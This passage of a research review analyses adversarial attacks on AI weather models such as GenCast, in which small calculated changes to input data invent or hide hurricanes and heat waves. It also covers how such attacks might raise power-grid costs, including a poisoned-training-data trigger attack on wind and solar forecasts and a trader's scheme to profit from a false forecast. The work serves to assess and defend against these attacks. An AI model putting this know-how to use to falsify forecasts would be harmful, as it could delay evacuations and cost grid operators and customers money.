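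The detection rates depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts, which Imgrund and colleagues don't state. This kind of test flags altered grids at least as often as clean ones, so a 0.2% detection rate for rain means that the false-alarm rate was 0.2% or lower. At ECMWF's pace of four forecasts a day, that is at most one false alarm every four months. Suppose the defender accepted a rate of 5%, or one false alarm every five days. If all the wind attacks were equally visible, the test would catch at least a quarter of them instead of 3%, which is still a weak defence.

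The rates also apply to forecasts that barely count as extreme. An attacker who used the full 0.25% budget would add about three times as much variance as one who stopped at 0.08%, and would be easier to detect.

### A better test than total variance

Imgrund and colleagues' detection test measures only the total amount of noise, so their results are too narrow to support their conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defence. The test ignores where the changes are and whether they form a pattern. The attack depends on that pattern, because the attacker chooses the signs of the changes so that their effects add up. A defender who knows the likely pattern can add up the evidence in the same way.

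Suppose the defender has a candidate pattern $p$, such as the gradient of tomorrow's forecast wind over London. Instead of squaring the errors, the defender multiplies each one by the matching entry in the pattern:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - x_i)\,p_i}{\sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

If the natural errors are independent, $M$ averages zero without an attack and has a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker's changes follow the pattern exactly, $M$ rises on average by $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon/\sigma_b$. The difference between the two tests is large, even for a single variable with 65,160 values and changes of 4% of the background error:

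| Test | Normal variation | Shift caused by the attack | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 361 | 104 | 0.3 |
| Matching a known pattern | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A defender doesn't know the attacker's goal but can test many possible ones. The model's weights are public, so the defender can use them, as the attacker does, to compute a pattern for each goal. Covering 1,000 cities, three variables and ten forecast times would take 30,000 patterns, and the largest $M$ by chance alone would be around 4. A pattern with a correlation of only 0.5 to the real perturbation would still give an $M$ of about 5.

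Real conditions would reduce this advantage, perhaps by a lot. Errors at neighbouring points are related, nobody knows the true weather at every point, and natural errors may tend to follow the patterns to which forecasts are most sensitive. An attacker who expected the test could also avoid the obvious patterns, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. The calculation shows that a test of total variance is a poor guide to whether an attack is detectable, but not that the defence would work. The perturbations may also break physical relationships between variables, which Imgrund and colleagues name as another possible way to detect them.

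### How local is the false forecast?

The attacker wants to change the forecast at one city, but the changes to the input are spread over the globe, and the search for them doesn't penalize changes to the forecast elsewhere. Imgrund and colleagues report how far the forecast moved at the chosen city, but they don't measure how far it moved everywhere else, which Deng and colleagues track as out-target error. A forecast with a false storm over Leipzig might therefore also show odd weather elsewhere, which could reveal the attack.

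*Guided Diffusion Sampling*, a study of whether small interventions could prevent dangerous rain, provides some evidence. For comparison, the researchers reran the attack with the opposite goal. They took 219 extreme rain events from 2022 and tried to remove the rain from a box reaching two degrees in each direction. They allowed changes only to temperature and wind, in one of the two input states, and looked just 12 hours ahead.

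Directly editing the weather data cut forecast rain in the box by 95%, but also changed the forecast outside it by an average of about 0.4 millimetres per grid point, if the published figures are in metres. The paper's own method guides GenCast's denoising instead. At one setting, it removed 80% of the rain in the box and changed the forecast outside by about a fiftieth as much as direct editing did.

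They also compared the places outside the box where GenCast forecast extreme rain before and after the attack. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the attack scored between 0.47 and 0.58, depending on how much displacement they allowed. Their own method scored at least 0.96. Yet in some of the published maps, the rain in the box vanishes and the areas next to it look untouched. A forecaster who checked only the surrounding region might find nothing wrong, even though the forecast had changed in many other parts of the world.

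Much of this wider damage seems specific to GenCast. When the researchers gave the same altered states to GraphCast, the average change outside the box was about 15 times smaller. The attack also removed less of the rain at the target, 48% instead of 95%. Comparing two models could therefore expose some attacks, but the false forecast would still partly carry over to the second model.

The attack also changed temperature and wind most at high altitudes, which is odd because heavy rain forms mostly in the lower and middle levels of the atmosphere. This suggests that the attack exploits GenCast's quirks more than the real atmosphere's sensitivity to such changes. Defenders could look for tampering at those altitudes in particular.

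These figures come from removing rain half a day ahead, so they may not hold for inventing a storm two days ahead. An attacker could also try to limit changes outside the target by penalizing them, as FABLE does. This would probably leave less of the budget for the target, as with the two towns. For wind and heat, the GenCast attack reached its thresholds with less than a third of the largest budget, and for rain with less than a fifth, so it may have room for such a penalty.

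## Hiding real storms and heat: Amphan, Katrina and the 2006 European heat wave

An attacker who can make GenCast forecast a false storm can also make it miss a real one by reversing the goal of the same search. Imgrund and colleagues tried this on stored data for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the European heat wave of 2006 and Cyclone Amphan in 2020. They altered the input from two and a half days before each event peaked, because by then GenCast's unaltered forecast already placed the event correctly. They allowed the attack the full noise budget of 0.25%.

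### The forecasts before and after

Amphan brought strong winds, heavy rain and widespread flooding to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka. GenCast correctly predicted that the storm would strengthen before landfall. The attack altered the data from before the storm strengthened, aiming to minimize rain in a box over the region where it was due. The new forecast showed no rain in the box. The forecast maps for the preceding hours show the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reaches land, so a forecaster who looked through them would find an ordinary explanation for the missing rain.

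Imgrund and colleagues call this sequence plausible, but they report no physical test of it. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes AI-generated storms whose winds looked convincing but did not fit the storms' pressure as physics requires, particularly near the centre. Comparing the false Amphan's winds with its pressure would show whether its weakening is physically plausible or only looks that way.

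In the heat wave case, the target box covered only the eastern part of the hot area, but the extreme heat also disappeared from the forecast next to the box. The forecast was also far too cold around the North Sea, at 5 to 10 °C. The sea there is usually warmer than that in July, so a forecaster would probably see that something was wrong.

Imgrund and colleagues suggest aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one. That should prevent the overshoot, but the attacker would also need to penalize changes outside the box, as in FABLE, to preserve the heat there. Such a penalty might make the forecast less believable, because a heat wave is a single connected weather system and a map showing only half of it may look stranger than a map showing none.

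Katrina had already passed Florida and was heading for New Orleans. The attack aimed both to lower the forecast wind at the real landfall site and to raise it at another point, and the forecast storm went to that second point. The researchers traced the storm's path by its lowest sea-level pressure, which the attack did not target directly, so GenCast had moved the pressure along with the wind. This makes the false track more convincing than a patch of strong wind alone.

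Froelich and Engelke (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, that standard attacks can also control GraphCast's cyclone tracks effectively on the quarter-degree grid. But the altered storms lack realistic contrasts in temperature, pressure-level height and wind. AI models trained to minimise squared error already tend to blur small features, and the attacks made the blurring worse, even in a version of GraphCast that other researchers had adjusted to keep more detail. Unusual blurring in a forecast hurricane could therefore be a sign of an attack. The Katrina test used a one-degree grid, which shows too little of a storm's inner structure to tell whether attacks on GenCast cause the same blurring.

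### What three cases can show

Three successes prove that an attack can hide an event, but they reveal little about how often it would. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three cases about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes the events were picked at random, whereas Imgrund and colleagues chose famous disasters and report no others. Katrina and the 2006 heat wave also fall within GenCast's training data, which covers 1979 to 2018, and nobody has checked whether that makes them easier or harder to hide.

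The study also summarises each forecast by the median of five ensemble members, which can make hiding an event look easier than it is. To remove rain from the median, the attack only has to remove it from three members. The other two may still show a cyclone, and a planner who prepares for any chance above 5% would still act on that 40% chance. The median can also lose rain that every member contains, if the members put it in different places. A better test would count how many members of a full ensemble still show the event.

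The low detection rates for false extremes don't apply here either. Those rates are for attacks that used the least noise that worked, while the three concealment attacks could use the full noise budget.

### Why a hidden event is more dangerous

Hiding a real cyclone from the forecast can leave people in its path with no time to evacuate, while a false alarm can cause a needless evacuation and make people trust the next warning less.

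A hidden event is also harder to notice than a fabricated one. Forecasters look for confirmation when a forecast shows extreme weather, but a forecast of ordinary weather matches what they expect on most days. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a service which consults a physics-based model only when the AI model predicts an extreme would never check a forecast from which an attacker had removed the extreme.

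Forecasters were already tracking Katrina, though, so changes to GenCast's input could have misled them about where the hurricane was going but could not have hidden its existence. An event that has not yet formed is easier to hide, because satellites and weather stations detect little sign of it.

The attacker also has to keep up the deception as new forecasts come out. A service that makes a forecast every 12 hours would make five in two and a half days, each from newer measurements. Imgrund and colleagues tested only one altered set of starting conditions per event. But delaying the warning by a day could be enough to disrupt an evacuation, so an attacker with that aim may not need to hide the storm until landfall.

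### A flaw in the model or a property of the weather?

A meteorologist might object that none of this proves a fault in GenCast. The atmosphere is sensitive to small changes, and perhaps a slightly different atmosphere really would have sent Katrina elsewhere. If so, GenCast's forecast was correct for the starting conditions it was given, which the attacker had falsified.

The butterfly effect alone is a poor basis for this objection, because AI models seem to lack it in its strict sense. In a physics-based model, smaller initial errors grow faster, since errors in small, short-lived features soon spread to larger ones. Selz and Craig found that small errors in AI models instead grow at the same rate whatever their size. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in further models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI forecasts are still chaotic, but tiny random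 errors grow much more slowly than in a physics-based model.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leaves out the smallest and fastest changes in the weather. Part of their evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When they ran the one-hour network continuously, tiny errors grew rapidly, almost as they do in a physics-based model. But its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

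In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day after the first few days. If GenCast is similar, a random error grows less than sixfold in two and a half days. With a background error of 1 °C, the attack's typical change is 0.07 °C, and a random error of that size would grow to about 0.4 °C. That is far too little to erase a heat wave, so the attack must succeed because of the pattern of its changes.

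The pattern also explains how GenCast could forecast Amphan correctly from a grid whose ordinary errors were about 14 times larger than the attack's changes. Ordinary errors almost never match the pattern the attacker needs. Even for a single variable, the attack at full budget is about 18 times stronger in that pattern than independent ordinary errors typically are, by the same arithmetic as in the test that matches a known pattern. A forecast can therefore be correct despite large ordinary errors and still fail after a much smaller calculated change. The same could be true of the real atmosphere if it responds to the same patterns as the model.

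### How meteorologists use the same gradients

Meteorologists computed such patterns long before AI models. An adjoint is a program that works backwards through a simplified copy of a physics-based model to find which changes in today's weather would most affect a chosen part of the forecast. ECMWF uses a related method to find fast-growing perturbations for its ensemble. The simplification holds for only a few days, and an adjoint takes a lot of work to write. For short forecasts, Mahendran and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it infeasible to calculate an effective perturbation for a physics-based model, although an attacker would still need an adjoint and the computers to run it.

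*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of model directly, using Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in 2010. The researchers used SFNO, an AI model from the FourCastNet family, to compute which changes would most strengthen the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. They then compared the result with an earlier one from the adjoint of a physics-based model.

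The two maps were very similar. Both showed a strip of moist air about 40 kilometres wide, stretching from west of the Azores toward Portugal. The AI model's pattern was coarser, with lower peaks. The model also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. The GenCast attack that removed rain likewise made its largest changes to temperature and wind at high altitudes, so unphysical responses to high-altitude conditions may be a weakness that several AI models share.

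Baño-Medina and colleagues also added changes of a realistic size to SFNO's input, following the pattern they had found. After 36 hours, the storm's kinetic energy had changed by 15 to 50 square metres per second squared from around 200, or at most about a quarter, while the attack on Amphan removed all the rain in the box. The comparison is loose, because the GenCast search refined its changes over 50 rounds and they had an extra day to grow. Still, it gives some idea of how much a storm changes when the model responds in a mostly physical way.

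Other researchers use the gradients to find out why a forecast went wrong. For Hurricane Ian, *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) traces the error to the starting data and suggests that the jet stream in that data should lie slightly farther south.

Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, adjusted GraphCast's starting data to bring its forecast as close as possible to what really happened, which cut the ten-day error by 85%. The same adjusted data improved Pangu-Weather's forecast about as much, so they thought the changes had mostly corrected errors in the original data.

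Their larger study, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), weakened that conclusion. It repeated the search for 732 starting times in 2020. GraphCast's ten-day error fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. At four days, GraphCast's error fell by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's fell by only 21%, and some of its forecasts got worse. The typical size of the changes also varies in a faint web pattern that matches GraphCast's internal mesh, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now think the changes correct a mixture of errors in the data and errors in the model.

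Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, attributed more of the improvement to the model. They ran eight AI models from published starting states for the 2021 heat wave, including the one from Vonich and Hakim, and the accuracy varied widely. They also found that many different starting states could lead to an accurate forecast. A starting state can help by cancelling the model's mistakes. For example, if a model always drifts two degrees too cold, starting it two degrees too warm gives the right answer.

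Vonich and Hakim ask whether their search is itself an adversarial attack. They argue that it isn't, partly because attacks increase the error while their search reduces it. That distinction holds only for untargeted attacks, since a targeted attack also reduces an error, the distance to the forecast the attacker wants. Their better argument is that each search had to match 56 successive weather maps over two weeks, which is hard to do by exploiting the model's quirks. On average, the changes also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. The GenCast attacks had to change only a few numbers in one region, so neither reason for confidence applies to them.

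### Making disasters on purpose

Some researchers search for worse weather than anyone has recorded, to help planners prepare for it. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) used the NeuralGCM model to produce a version of the 2021 heat wave that was 3.7 °C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary runs. NeuralGCM solves the equations of the atmosphere and uses a neural network to correct for what they leave out, so its response is better evidence about real weather than GenCast's. Froelich and Engelke's work on cyclones builds on this study.

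*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used NeuralGCM in an experiment similar to the Katrina attack. The experiment started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and searched for a small change to the starting weather that would instead produce a deep storm off the US East Coast two days later, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In the altered forecast, Fiona turned sharply west and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 without the change and 940 for Sandy. The search moved the storm to the target within the first 200 of 1,000 rounds, and the remaining rounds made it stronger.

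Most of the effect came from changes to the weather outside the hurricane. Changes to the storm alone mainly delayed its movement north. Changes everywhere else shifted a trough, a dip in the high-altitude winds, so that it merged with the hurricane. The trough became slightly colder than the records for that date and hour at two weather balloon stations in Virginia, so the result is at the edge of what happens in real weather. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none produced a similar storm.

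So at least part of the atmosphere's physics allows small, calculated changes to redirect a hurricane within two days. But NeuralGCM ran on a grid with points 2.8 degrees apart, too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core, and its neural network may have contributed to the result.

### Running the altered weather in a physics-based model

A direct way to settle the question is to give the altered data to a physics-based model:

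1. Start the physics-based model from the real grid and check that it forecasts Amphan's rain.
2. Start it again from the grid that the attack altered.
3. Start it from several grids with random changes of the same size, for comparison.

If the rain disappears only in the second run, the attack exploited a real sensitivity of the atmosphere, at least as the equations describe it. If the rain stays, the attack exploited a quirk of GenCast. Comparing GenCast's forecast with a physics-based one from the same data would defend only against the second kind of attack, because in the first case the physics-based forecast would also miss the rain.

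Nobody has published this test for a targeted attack. Imgrund and colleagues report no such run, and Vonich and Hakim leave it to future work. Pu and colleagues came closest. They computed the most damaging changes for typhoon forecasts in the AI model FuXi, then tried those changes in the physics-based model WRF. For Typhoon Chanthu, the changes pushed the five-day forecast more than 1,400 kilometres off course in both models.

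Several studies have now computed changes in one model and tried them in another:

| Purpose of the changes | Computed in | Tried in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove rain from a box | GenCast | GraphCast | 48% of the rain removed, instead of 95% |
| match the real weather | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | error down 21% at four days, instead of 62% |
| turn Fiona into a storm like Sandy | coarse NeuralGCM | finer NeuralGCM | 929 hectopascals, instead of 919 |
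| make a typhoon forecast as wrong as possible | FuXi | WRF | more than 1,400 km off course in both |

The changes in the last two rows carried over best, and both searches had safeguards against quirks. Pu and colleagues removed from the gradient all detail finer than about 200 kilometres. Hakim and Agrawal penalised changes that made the forecast jump in its first hour. The GenCast attack has no comparable safeguard, so its changes will probably carry over less well.

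The small size of the GenCast attack's changes is another reason for doubt. Pu and colleagues allowed changes about as large as the ordinary error in the starting data, which moved Typhoon Chanthu by 1,400 kilometres in five days. When they halved the size of the changes, the displacement fell to less than 400 kilometres. The GenCast attack's typical change is only about 7% of the ordinary error. If the displacement shrank in proportion, changes that small would move the typhoon by about 100 kilometres in five days, yet the attack moved Katrina's landfall in half that time. This comparison is rough, because Pu and colleagues changed only wind and temperature over one part of the world, while the GenCast attack could change every variable everywhere. Together with the impossible cold around the North Sea, the comparison suggests that quirks of GenCast explain much of what the attack achieved,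 but that some real sensitivity in the atmosphere contributed to the shift in Katrina's track.

The test should not be hard to run, because Imgrund and colleagues have published their code and WRF is free to download. But WRF covers only one region at a time, so a global physics-based model would be better for changes that extend over the whole Earth.

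## False wind and solar forecasts: what they could cost a power system

Imgrund and colleagues write that an attacker might alter regional wind forecasts to cause economic harm. Grid operators and electricity traders act on such forecasts every day, so a false one can quickly cost money. The researchers cited below altered the inputs of smaller models that predict wind power, demand or prices, and they used only stored data and simulated grids. None of them traced the effects of an attack on a global weather model through to electricity bills.

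### How a grid uses forecasts

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, but many power stations need hours to start, so operators plan in two stages. The day before, a program uses forecast demand to choose the cheapest set of generators to run each hour. On the day, a second program divides the actual demand among the running generators. Operators also keep a reserve of spare capacity that can respond quickly. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) simulates a simple version of this process, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand.

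Wind and solar farms supply as much power as the weather allows, and other plants supply the rest. If the wind forecast is too high, too few of those other plants will be running, and if it is too low, the operator pays to start plants it doesn't need.

The same errors can cost traders money. A wind farm's owner sells tomorrow's expected output in the day-ahead market. If the farm produces less than that, the owner must buy power in the intraday market, which stays open until shortly before delivery, or pay the grid operator for the imbalance. Both tend to be expensive when the whole region is short of wind, because other sellers need to buy power too.

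### Why small wind errors matter

The power that a turbine takes from the wind is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,C_p\,v^3$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ the area the blades sweep, $C_p$ the share of the wind's energy that the turbine captures, and $v$ the wind speed. Below the rated speed, at which the turbine reaches full output, $C_p$ changes little and power grows with the cube of wind speed. A forecast of 10 metres per second instead of 8 therefore nearly doubles the expected output, since $(10/8)^3 \approx 1.95$.

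For a simplified turbine that reaches full output at 12 metres per second, the cube gives these values:

| Wind speed | Share of full output |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 30% |
| 8.5 m/s | 36% |
| 10 m/s | 58% |
| 12 to about 25 m/s | 100% |
| above about 25 m/s | 0%, because the turbine shuts down to protect itself |

Wind speed errors between 12 and 25 metres per second don't change the forecast of power output, but a false storm of the kind created in GenCast could push the forecast wind past the shutdown speed and cut a whole region's expected output to zero. Solar output rises roughly in proportion to sunlight, so a 10% error in sunlight causes an output error of about 10%, while a 10% error in wind speed can cause one of 33%.

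As an illustration of the cost, take 3.5 gigawatts of these turbines and a forecast of 10 metres per second on a day when the wind blows at 8. The shortfall is about 1 gigawatt. If it lasts six hours, and replacement power costs 50 euros per megawatt-hour more than the day-ahead price, the bill is

$$1{,}000\ \text{MW} \times 6\ \text{h} \times 50\ \text{€/MWh} = 300{,}000\ \text{€}$$

Forecasting a wind speed of 8.5 metres per second instead of 8 would cause the same shortfall across about 17 gigawatts of turbines. Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind turbines in 2021.

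### Two wind power models under attack

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two kinds of neural network that turn a wind forecast into a power forecast for the next eight hours. They altered the wind speeds in the forecast by half a metre per second.

The first kind, an LSTM (a network that processes a series step by step), predicts the output of a single wind farm. Its inputs are the farm's output over the past 12 hours and one forecast wind speed for each hour ahead. The researchers trained a separate LSTM for each of ten Australian farms. The second kind, a CNN (a network designed for images), predicts wind power for the whole of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed, each with 100 by 85 points.

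The attacker had white-box access and could change every wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The errors below are percentages of installed capacity.

| Model and training | No attack | Random noise | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms, ordinary | 12.9 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Germany, ordinary | 5.2 | 5.2 | 46.2 |
| Wind farms, adversarial | 13.2 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

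The change in wind speed explains only part of the jump to 46.2%. Heinrich and colleagues used the power curve of a common German turbine to calculate that a change of 0.5 metres per second should never shift output by more than 10% of full power, so the rest of the error comes from the neural network.

They suspect the large input is to blame. For each hour it predicts, the German model reads five maps containing 42,500 wind speeds in total. By the square-root rule for aligned changes, an attacker could get up to about 200 times the effect of random noise. The wind-farm model has only a few inputs to align. In one published example, the attacker could steer it onto a chosen forecast only by allowing changes 20 times as large, around 10 metres per second. The false power forecast then had much the same shape as the altered wind, as it should in a sound model.

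Heinrich and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, in which the power forecast had to rise, fall, stay flat or zigzag. To grade the models they devised the Total Adversarial Robustness Score, or TARS, which runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). It combines the damage to the forecast with the attacker's progress toward the target:

$$R_p = \min\left(e^{\,1-E'/E},\,1\right) \qquad R_d = \min\left(e^{\,1-d/d'},\,1\right) \qquad \text{TARS} = \frac{2R_pR_d}{R_p+R_d}$$

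$E$ and $E'$ are the forecast's error before and during the attack, and $d$ and $d'$ are its distances from the attacker's target. An attack that doubles the error and halves the distance gives 0.37 for each part and for the total. The wind-farm models scored at least 0.86 against all four targets, and the German model scored 0.01 or less.

The score penalizes accurate models more heavily because it is relative to their normal error. An attack that added five percentage points of error would give $R_p$ a value of 0.68 for the wind-farm models but 0.39 for the German model. A grid operator's costs depend on how many megawatts are missing, so the errors in the table are a better guide to cost than the score. In this case, both lead to the same conclusion.

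### What adversarial training costs

The bottom two rows of the table show results for a defence called adversarial training. In each round of training, a program attacks the current model, and the model learns to give the right answer for the altered maps. For Germany, this cut the error under attack from 46.2% to 7.8% and raised the TARS for the four targets to between 0.69 and 0.79. It barely helped the wind-farm models, which were less vulnerable to begin with.

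But the defence raised the German model's error on ordinary days from 5.2% to 6.2%. If the cost of an error is proportional to its size, the defence lowers total costs only when an attacker alters more than about one forecast in 40. The threshold would be lower if very large errors cause blackouts, because the cost of those errors would be far out of proportion to their size. An operator could instead plan with the ordinary model and run the hardened one beside it to detect attacks, though Heinrich and colleagues did not test this.

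### From a wrong demand forecast to a power cut

Chen, Tan and Zhang had earlier traced the effects of an attack through to power stations. They trained three neural networks to predict Switzerland's electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts from an online weather service. They then altered only the temperatures, by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), which raised the average error of the demand forecasts from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%.

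The attacker in this study does not need the model's weights. In one version, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and computes gradients on that. In the other, the attacker queries the real model with one temperature raised slightly and then lowered slightly, and estimates the gradient from the two forecasts. Querying a demand model this way is more practical than querying a global weather model, because some companies sell demand forecasts on request.

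Chen, Tan and Zhang fed the false forecasts into a simulated grid with seven generators. When the attacker pushed demand forecasts up, the operator started unneeded generators. On some days, larger perturbations added roughly $300,000 to $350,000 in costs, four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. Pushing the forecasts down did more harm, because the running generators could not meet demand on 27 to 31% of days and the operator had to cut off some customers (load shedding).

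That rate is probably too high for a real grid. A reserve of 3% is about 240 megawatts at typical Swiss demand, while the attack lowered some forecasts by more than 1,000 megawatts. The simulated operator also could not buy power from abroad or start another plant when the error became obvious.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that changing a demand model's inputs by up to 5% raised the cost of generating power in Texas by 17% over three months, and by 23% when wind supplied more than 40% of the electricity. The increase was concentrated between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., and in some hours the attack lowered costs. The paper's cost model assumes that surplus power goes to waste once the batteries are full. Real operators can usually turn a power station down, so 17% may be an overestimate.

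*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a local network recovering from a blackout. The network restarts as four separate islands, each of which reconnects customers in stages according to forecast demand. Altering a few of the weather values used in those forecasts affected the islands very differently. In the worst-hit island, four altered values left 81% of demand without power. In another, six left 22% without power. A third lost about 1%, and the fourth recovered fully.

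The 81% comes from a plan with almost no spare capacity. In the worst island, the step that failed was planned for 2,822 kilowatts of demand, and actual demand was 2,844, less than 1% higher. The Swiss models were off by 1.5% or more even with unaltered data. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate unless someone attacks it, so their result is a stronger argument for keeping spare capacity during a restart than for worrying about this particular attack.

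### Large errors that cost little

A bigger forecast error does not always mean a bigger bill. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studies factories that save money by running hardest when electricity is cheap. A neural network predicts the next day's German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of wind, solar power and demand, and a second program then schedules the factory. The attacker, again with white-box access, alters the inputs to the price model.

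They compared an untargeted attack with one that tries to flip the day's prices around their average, so that cheap hours look expensive. The untargeted attack caused errors two to three times as large but cost the factories much less. Suppose power costs 40 euros at night and 100 in the evening. If a false forecast gives 90 and 150, it is badly wrong, but the factory still runs at night. If the forecast swaps the two prices, its average is right, but the factory runs in the evening, when power is actually more expensive.

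Even the flipping attack did little damage while it stayed hard to notice, which Kortmann and Cramer take to mean changes of at most 0.1 standard deviations. They simulated four factories for November 2024:

| Product | Normal power use | Saved by flexible running | Lost to a hard-to-notice attack | Lost to an obvious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Copper | 15 MW | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
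| Aluminium | 90 MW | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | 100 MW | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

All four kept more than 90% of their savings under the hard-to-notice attack. Only the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices, and only under the obvious attack, with changes of 0.5 standard deviations. In summer, solar power makes midday electricity so reliably cheap that flipping the prices was difficult. The limit of 0.1 comes from looking at graphs of the altered data, so it is a judgement about what people would notice, and a detection program might do better or worse.

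Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, designed an attack to raise the cost of running a power system. They tampered with the training data of solar and wind power models so that a faint pattern in later input, the trigger, would produce a false forecast. Without the trigger, the models worked almost normally. The attacker searched for the timing and shape of false forecast that would most disrupt the grid's plans. Under attack, the cost of running four simulated local networks averaged 18.5% above the lowest achievable, compared with 1.3% when the model had not been tampered with. A competing attack changed the forecast more but did less damage.

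In one case the false forecast overestimated solar power. The operator did not charge the batteries enough in advance, had to buy electricity at peak prices, and interrupted electric car charging in the evening. Two standard anomaly detectors were hardly better than guessing at detecting the tampered data. But the attacker needs access to the model twice, once to corrupt its training data and again to insert the trigger.

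### The step these studies leave out

All of these attackers directly change the inputs to a power, demand or price model. An attacker who works through GenCast instead changes the atmospheric data it starts from, days before the forecast time, and cannot directly edit the wind forecast that results.

Direct access may be the easier of the two to obtain. Many energy companies get their weather data from outside suppliers over the internet, and Chao and colleagues point out that such data often lacks strong cryptographic protection. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes an attack on renewable energy forecasts through this route, with changes chosen to maximise cost and carbon emissions. But tampering with one supplier's feed affects only that supplier's customers, while a false global forecast would reach everyone who uses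 it.

The two routes also need different defences. The attack on the German model raised and lowered wind speeds at thousands of points in a pattern tailored to the network. An attacker would struggle to make a global model produce that pattern, because its grid is coarser and its winds at each step have to follow from those at the previous step. The 46% error is therefore a poor guide to what an attack on GenCast could do to German wind power forecasts.

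Yet a global attack can work without that pattern. It can change the forecast wind by many metres per second over a whole region, and even a robust power model will carry the error into its power forecast. The wind-farm models did this when Heinrich and colleagues gave them large changes in wind. Adversarial training makes a power model ignore small, odd changes in its input, but it does not enable the model to recognize that a smooth and believable wind forecast is wrong.

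Deng and colleagues criticise earlier work on energy forecasts for ignoring how weather varies from place to place. The criticism is fair for the wind-farm models but not for the German maps. The research gap is wider for solar power because FABLE's radiation test used sunlight above the clouds. A useful next experiment would be to alter GenCast's input, feed the false wind forecast into a power model, and use the resulting power forecast to schedule a simulated grid.

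### Who would profit

A trader could profit from a false forecast of strong wind, which would lower the day-ahead price because sellers would expect plenty of cheap power. The trader would buy at that price, wait for the correct forecast, and resell in the intraday market to wind farm owners who now need electricity. With the difference of 50 euros per megawatt-hour from the earlier illustration, 200 megawatts for six hours would earn 60,000 euros.

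The false forecast only has to last until the day-ahead market closes, because the trader profits when the next forecast is correct. Owners of batteries and fast-starting gas plants would gain from the same shortage, whether or not they were involved in the attack.

Still, 60,000 euros is a small reward for an attack that Imgrund and colleagues consider beyond typical cybercriminals. A larger position would earn more but would also move the price against the trader, and repeated profitable trades just before forecast errors would look suspicious. A state that wants to cause shortages doesn't need to make a profit, but it has to overcome the grid's safety margins.

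### What the grid would absorb

Reserves protect a grid against blackouts better than against extra costs. On a grid with 60 gigawatts of demand, a 3% reserve is 1.8 gigawatts, enough to cover the missing gigawatt in the illustration. The replacement power still costs money, and until the operator rebuilds the reserve, the grid has less backup if a power station fails.

In the Texas simulation, batteries helped most when the forecast was too high at some times and too low at others. An attacker who always pushes the forecast in the same direction can leave batteries either full and unable to store more energy, or empty and unable to supply any.

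Updated forecasts would cut the cost further. If an untampered forecast arrives in time to arrange cheaper power for the last four of the six hours, at an extra 10 euros per megawatt-hour instead of 50, the bill falls from 300,000 euros to 140,000. Wind farms also measure their own output, so the error becomes clear once output falls short of the forecast. Kortmann and Cramer left intraday trading out of their simulations, and the Swiss study has no updates between the day-ahead plan and real time, so neither measures this benefit.

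Using several forecast suppliers helps if their errors are independent. If a company averages four forecasts and an attacker has falsified one by 1 gigawatt, the average is off by only 250 megawatts. But suppliers may run different models from the same altered weather data. When researchers used GenCast's gradients to alter data so that rain disappeared from its forecast, GraphCast's forecast from the same data lost about half as much rain. If wind forecasts responded the same way, one would be off by 1 gigawatt and the other three by 500 megawatts each, so the average would be off by 625 megawatts.

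## False forecasts for farmers: evidence from monsoon forecasts in India

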